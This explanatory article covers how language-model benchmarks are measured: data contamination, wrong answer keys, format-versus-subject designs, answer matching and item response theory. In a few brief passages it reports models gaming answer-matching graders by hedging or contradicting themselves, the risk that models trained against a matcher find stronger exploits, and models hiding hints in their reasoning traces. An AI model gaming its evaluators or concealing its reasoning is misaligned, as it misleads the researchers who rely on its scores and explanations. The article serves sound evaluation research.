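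The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 70B, had the smallest drops on the English MMLU questions. The prompt asked for only a letter. Reasoning models can produce a long trace before giving that letter, but most other models probably gave it immediately. The reasoning models may therefore have done better partly because they could check each option first.

Memorisation explains only part of the drop, because rejecting every other option is harder than recognising the right one. Suppose a model has never seen the test but judges any single option correctly 90% of the time. To choose "None of the other answers", it must reject all three wrong options. If its errors are independent, it will do so about 0.9³ = 73% of the time. At 80% per option, the figure is 51%. Models may also avoid "None of the other answers" because it is rarely correct in ordinary tests.

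The average drop was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. The exam questions had never been public, so most of the drop on MMLU probably has causes other than contamination. The 7-point difference could reflect leaked MMLU questions, but the exams were also easier for most models, and some exam questions had only three options, which left fewer to reject.

The comparison between languages gives no further evidence of contamination. On average, accuracy fell less on questions in their original language, which models are more likely to have seen, than on translated ones. On MMLU, the drop was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the exams, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. The preprint's summary wrongly reports a larger drop in the original language, while the summary of the 2026 version describes the differences between languages as minimal.

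For a larger study by the same research group, *To What Extent Is LLM Performance on Multiple-Choice Questions Driven by Data Leakage?*, Sánchez Salido, Ghajari and colleagues (2026) collected 11,881 questions from Spanish undergraduate exams whose answer keys had never been public. Five models still did well on general and factual questions, but much worse on topics such as Spanish law. The researchers conclude that contamination is not the main reason for high scores on public tests.

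Their estimate that at least 99.97% of the questions are free of meaningful exposure is probably a little too high. In a sample of 287 questions with possible matches online, they found 18 on student forums and similar sites that included answer keys, but didn't count these as contaminated. Counting them would lower the figure to about 99.7%, which wouldn't affect the conclusion.

All these models are now old. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. Most had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. The large drops for models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo may therefore be weak evidence about current ones.

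### Wrong answer keys

Some MMLU questions have the wrong answer in the key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues had experts check a sample of questions, and released the corrected questions as MMLU-Redux. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, though virology was an extreme case. The paper describes several kinds of error, including missing context and copying mistakes, such as listing C as the answer when the original source has B.

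In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance looked for wrong answer keys in MMLU by comparing the answers of 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer on 69 of 5,406 questions where that answer differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of the 69, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63.

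One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall, but the models answered that only net exports fall. The models are right, because GDP counts only what a country produces. The purchase raises consumer spending and lowers net exports by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change.

Flagging only the keys that differ from all 12 models' answers misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys in this set, and this method flagged only 34 of them, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 it found imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The true total could be higher, because the experts and the models are more likely to catch obvious errors.

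A 2.9% error rate in the answer key hardly matters for a weak model but matters a lot for a strong one. Suppose a model correctly answers every question that the key gets wrong. Those questions account for about 7% of its recorded errors if it scores 60%, but 58% if it scores 95%. A perfect model would score only 97.1%, so differences between models near that level could depend more on errors in the key than on the models. A model that scores 99% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key, either because it made the same mistakes or because it memorised the key.

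When models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the key may be wrong, or the models may share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or several options were correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, traces unanimous wrong answers on GPQA to conventions or rules of thumb that all the models applied. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both answered incorrectly on a benchmark of questions about images, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% by chance.

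Removing doubtful questions can also raise scores simply because those questions are hard. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions and flagged 125 as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or open to another answer. Without those questions, all 12 models scored two to three points higher, and their order barely changed. But the leading models disagreed on 552 of the 612 questions, or every model got them wrong. Removing hard questions raises scores even if their keys are correct, so the gain doesn't reliably measure how much bad keys had lowered the scores.

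### When a sound trace looks like a mistake

Wrong keys can distort not only scores but also studies of reasoning traces. Suppose the key to the counting problem lists 53 because its writer forgot to subtract the multiples of 15. A model first adds 33 and 20 to get 53, then notices the double counting and corrects its answer to 47. A program that compares each answer with the key would record that the model gave up a correct answer, which Caldarella and colleagues call harmful overthinking. If the model instead started with 47 and changed to 53 by making the key-writer's mistake, the program would record a successful correction.

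Wrong answer keys probably explain only a small part of the 11% rate of harmful overthinking found on multiple-choice questions. If 3% of the keys were wrong, as in MMLU, they could account for at most about 3 of those 11 points, and only if the model first gave the keyed answer and then changed it on every question with a wrong key. But the questions on which a strong model moves away from the keyed answer are the most likely to have a wrong key, so researchers should check those keys first.

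Wrong answer keys can also distort hint tests. If a hint names a correct option that the key marks as wrong, a model may switch to that option because it is correct. The trace would then contain a good argument and no mention of the hint, and a grader would count the trace as unfaithful.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes how a faulty question distorted a study of reasoning. The study measured how often models in 11 languages showed a particular reasoning failure, and its automated judge seemed biased against weaker models. Much of this apparent bias came from one round of two problems. Two of the nine translations in that round had lost an essential clause, so the question no longer matched its answer. The models had solved the question they received, and human raters generally found no reasoning failure, but the automated judge recorded one. Excluding that round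 reduced the apparent bias from a factor of 1.81 to 1.17.

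## How can a study separate the effect of format from the effect of reasoning?

A researcher can separate the two effects with a crossed design, in which the same models answer the same questions in several formats, and the questions cover at least two subjects. Most of the studies described so far varied only the format, varied only the subject, or changed both together.

### A crossed design

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 four-option physics questions and 1,000 four-option law questions, all of which make sense without their options. Each model answers them in options-first, no-options and reason-first formats. For the reason-first format, the researcher adds the options to the trace from the no-options run and asks the model for a letter. Because the no-options and reason-first formats share a trace, any difference between their scores comes from the final choice, provided the model can't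 reason again before choosing.

The two sets of questions should also be equally difficult. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) measures difficulty by the share of students nationwide who got each question wrong on South Korea's college entrance exam. For physics and law, the error rates would have to come from comparable groups of people. Matching the questions on the tested models' free-form scores would be a mistake, because it would force the free-form difference between subjects to zero.

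The numbers in this table are invented. The scores in the two formats with options include a correction for guessing, which turns raw options-first scores of 86.5% and 82% into 82% and 76%. The last two columns show how often the model went back and changed a step.

| Format | Physics score | Law score | Physics traces with a changed step | Law traces with a changed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options first | 82% | 76% | 20% | 24% |
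| Reason first | 74% | 54% | Same traces as no options | Same traces as no options |
| No options | 72% | 50% | 45% | 47% |

The format effect is the options-first result minus the no-options result. For scores, it is 10 points in physics and 26 in law, an average of 18. The subject effect is the physics result minus the law result, which is 6 points with options first and 22 without options, an average of 14. The interaction is the difference between the two format effects, 26 − 10 = 16 points.

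In this example, options make models change steps less often, by 25 points in physics and 23 in law. These format effects are similar, so the interaction is only 2 points. The average subject effect is −3 points. But options raise scores much more in law than in physics.

A researcher who compared only multiple-choice physics with free-form law would find a 32-point gap and might attribute all of it to the subject. The reason-first scores show that in law, 4 of the 26 points come from choosing an option after reasoning, and the other 22 depend on seeing the options during the reasoning.

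Other results would support other conclusions:

| Pattern | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| A similar format effect in both subjects | Format matters, and its effect in physics is a good guide to its effect in law |
| A similar subject effect in every format | Subject matters, and multiple choice measures the difference fairly |
| A large interaction | The effect of removing options has to be measured in each subject |
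| No effects, with narrow margins of error | The finding carries over between these formats and subjects |

With 100 questions per subject, the 16-point interaction would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions per subject, the margin would be about 6 points. Both margins are calculated as if the formats were independent samples. Comparing results on the same question across formats would usually narrow them.

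A standard analysis predicts whether each answer is correct from the format, the subject and their interaction, and gives every question its own baseline difficulty. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a model of this kind for two other test conditions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tests whether including the interaction improves its model's fit. These models measure effects as odds ratios, which can lead to different conclusions than percentage points when scores are near 100%. With the raw scores in the example, providing answer options multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 in physics and 4.6 in law, so the interaction is still present when measured this way.

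The researcher should also include physics questions that don't need calculation and law questions that do, such as those about damages, so that an effect of calculation isn't mistaken for an effect of subject.

### Real comparisons of matched questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) came close to this design by testing five models on 220 questions from five benchmarks, with each question in a multiple-choice and a free-form version. Removing the options lowered MMLU scores by 9.2 points but raised scores by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. However, Gringras didn't match the benchmarks for difficulty, and the grading method changed along with the format, since a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the free-form ones.

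A researcher can grade every format in the same way by having models write out their answers in words even when they see options, as in *ABCD* (2026). For numerical answers, the researcher should also check whether strict grading explains the gap. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) does this by regrading the computed answers with tolerances of 10% and 20%.

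Averages can hide changes in individual answers. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven systems judged six medical cases with and without answer options, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed between right and wrong. Ten were right only without options and six only with them, so the net change was four verdicts. Six of those ten came from one spine case, so the study provides little evidence about which format is harder in general.

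Recording whether a model answers each question correctly in both formats, in neither, only with options or only without them would show which results change with the format. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a study of questions about long recordings, reports that 21% of cases were right in both formats, 15% were wrong in both, 19% were right only with options and 6% were right only without them. It leaves out the other 39%, where the free-form answers were partly correct. Some answers would also change if a model answered the same question again in the same format, so researchers need several attempts in each format.

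### Answer matching

The no-options format needs a reliable grader. In answer matching, a language model only has to decide whether a response means the same as the reference answer. Without a reference, the model has to work out whether the response is correct, which is harder.

In the counting problem with the answer 47, a judge that doesn't subtract the multiples of 15 would accept 53. A matcher can reject 53 just by comparing it with 47.

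Chandak and colleagues compared grading methods using Scott's pi, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of responses on which two graders agree. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If one grader marks a share p of the responses correct, the other marks a share q correct, and m is the average of p and q, then Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)².

Suppose 70% of a model's responses are correct. A grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Here m is 0.85 and Pₑ is 0.745, so the grader's π is about −0.18, which is worse than chance. A grader that marks 70% of responses correct and agrees with the truth on 90% of all responses has a π of about 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

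Chandak and colleagues first tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can check whether a free-form answer is correct.

| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as a matcher | 0.97 |
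| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

The two DeepSeek-V3 results give the clearest comparison because the same model graded the same responses. Access to the reference answer raised its agreement from 0.72 to 0.98.

The 0.26 for multiple choice is harder to interpret because it also includes chance variation between attempts. It comes from comparing the model's multiple-choice answer with its separate free-form answer. But in 85% of the disagreements, the model was right only when it had options. Chance variation alone wouldn't produce such a one-sided pattern unless free-form scores were much lower to begin with.

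Judging each option separately gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement was only 0.43. Two methods can produce nearly the same average while marking different questions correct. This matters for research on traces, which often selects them by whether their answers were right.

### Agreement with human graders

A program can't check most answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, so two of the researchers graded responses from four models by hand. They then kept only the questions that both thought were specific enough to answer without the options and had only one correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

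On both benchmarks, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did clearly worse, and multiple choice did worse still. In more than 80% of their errors, the strongest judges accepted a wrong response.

The human graders also compared responses with the reference answer, so the study shows that a matcher can do this comparison almost as well as a person. It does not show that the reference answer is correct, and a matcher will grade responses wrongly where the answer key is wrong.

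### Rankings and cost

Answer matching also changed how the models ranked. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Several smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose.

Other studies found more stable rankings. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models answered the same 150 questions about the news with and without five answer options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 70% or 71% without them, but the models' ranking didn't change. Researchers therefore can't assume that the ranking of a new set of models will change, or stay the same, when the options are removed.

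Chandak and colleagues compared the total cost of testing 17 models and found that answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 cost no more than multiple choice, and matching with Llama 4 Scout could cost less. Models wrote longer responses when they saw options, because they often solved the problem first and then went through the options if their result wasn't listed. Running the matcher added little to the cost. This comparison applies to models that reason before answering, and multiple choice would be much cheaper if models replied with only a letter.

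### What answer matching can't grade well

Answer matching doesn't work for questions that depend on their options, and it can reject correct answers when a question has several. If the reference answer to a question about renewable energy is "wind", a matcher will reject "solar" even if both are right. The benchmark's designers can list every acceptable answer, but this is impractical when there are many.

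Long answers often have no single reference answer. Two sound proofs, for example, may have almost nothing in common. *RefGrader* (2025) grades competition proofs by sorting known solutions into groups and comparing each new proof with the most similar group. Essays usually need a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) uses rubrics for 24 exam questions. Eight of them, including essays and translations, have no official answer, so the researchers couldn't check whether a known good answer to those questions would earn full marks.

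Matchers also make mistakes. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, prompted models to write long responses, hedge between several answers, or give the correct answer and then contradict it. These tricks mostly lowered scores. But one small matcher, Gemma-2-2B, accepted far too many responses and sometimes marked every response in part of GPQA-Diamond as correct. The tricks were simple, and a model trained against a matcher might find more effective ones.

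Clear rules prevent some grading errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) gives each numerical question its own range of acceptable answers and specifies how to grade responses that list several answers. Researchers should still grade a sample by hand in every format and subject, because a matcher that is stricter in law than in physics would create a false interaction between format and subject.

### How dropping questions biases the comparison

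Researchers usually drop questions that don't work without answer options, and this can change the measured format effect. Chandak and colleagues filtered out more than half of the questions, which shifted the mix towards science and mathematics and sharply reduced the number of law, psychology and history questions.

In the invented example, the format effect is 10 points in physics and 26 in law. With equal numbers of questions in each subject, the average is 18. Suppose the filter keeps 800 of the physics questions but only 200 of the law questions. The average over the remaining questions is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 26, or about 13 points. The measured effect has fallen by about 5 points, even though the models' answers are the same.

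Reporting each subject separately solves this problem, but it doesn't correct for selection within a subject. The law questions that are kept probably have short, definite answers, such as a time limit for filing a claim. Questions about which argument is strongest are more likely to be dropped. The remaining law questions may then resemble physics questions, which would make the two subjects look more alike than they are.

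Keeping unsuitable questions causes the opposite error. Gringras found that three of the 50 MMLU questions referred to their missing answer options. In the runs that called the models directly, removing those three questions cut the advantage of multiple choice by almost a third, from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

Researchers can keep more questions by rewriting those that don't work in free-form format, as long as every format uses the new wording. They can also report multiple-choice scores on the questions they drop. If these scores differ greatly from those on the questions they kept, the measured format effect may not apply to the whole benchmark. Similar scores would be some evidence that it does, but not proof, because researchers can't measure the format effect on a question that has no free-form version.

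### Checking what each question measures

Even a well-matched set of questions may measure something other than its label suggests. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, looks for this by analysing which models get which questions right. It builds on item response theory, a method from human testing that estimates each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. BenchMIRT allows for several abilities at once. In a standard model with two abilities, the chance of a correct answer is

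P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ show how much the question depends on each, and b reflects the question's difficulty.

Ai2 analyzed results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Its method used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, and it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a social bias test that researchers often count as a safety benchmark, was much more closely related to general reasoning than to safety.

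A researcher could include each question twice, once with answer options and once without. If the versions with options depended on an ability that the free-form versions didn't, this would be evidence of a separate test-taking skill. The method would miss any help that the options gave all models equally, because it would treat those questions as easier. It also doesn't show what the abilities it finds are. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports this limitation in its own analysis of a safety benchmark, which showed that one dimension was too few but not what the others represented.

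These statistical methods may also be less reliable for AI models than for people. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods were developed for. A hundred models is a small sample compared with those used in human testing, and many of the models are closely related. Ai2 found that the ordinary average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on new questions.

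### The case for keeping multiple choice

Multiple choice takes little compute when models answer briefly, and a program can grade it exactly, so two laboratories that grade the same letters will get the same score. Free-form answers need a matcher to compare them with the reference answer, and two matchers may grade the same answer differently. Lucky guesses still add noise to multiple-choice scores, but researchers can estimate that noise more easily than a matcher's errors.

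Another reason to keep multiple-choice testing is that many older scores exist only in that form, and researchers can't rerun models that companies have withdrawn. Chandak and colleagues also suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, because a model that does well only under answer matching may be exploiting errors in the matcher.

Researchers can also make existing questions harder to answer by elimination. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines the options from several related questions into one list. With five four-option questions about the same passage, the model must match each question to one of 20 options. The chance of guessing all five correctly falls from about one in 1,000 to one in 1.9 million.

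On questions about long passages, this lowered scores by 3 points for the strongest of 11 models and by 24 points for the two that lost the most. Scores recovered when the researchers replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones, so the length of the list wasn't the cause. But the models answered with little or no extended reasoning. The correct answer was also still on the list, so the method makes elimination less useful but doesn't test whether a model can compose an answer.

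### What a paper on reasoning traces should report

A paper that draws conclusions from traces should give readers enough detail to judge where those conclusions apply:

- The number of questions in each subject and format, how many options they have, and whether the model saw them before or after it reasoned.
- How many questions need calculation, and how the researchers matched difficulty across subjects.
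- Trace measures for each combination of subject and format, instead of one average. If the model reasons first and then chooses an option, Raman and colleagues recommend reporting the reasoning and the choice separately.
- The grading method for each format, with its agreement with human graders on a sample.
- Which questions the researchers dropped or rewrote, and how models scored on the dropped ones with options.
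- The number of attempts per question, the limit on trace length and how many traces reached it.
- When the questions became public, and whether anyone checked the answer key.

The title and summary should also name the tasks. A study using only GPQA-Diamond can support the claim that "models hide hints on four-option science questions", but not the broader claim that "models hide their reasoning".
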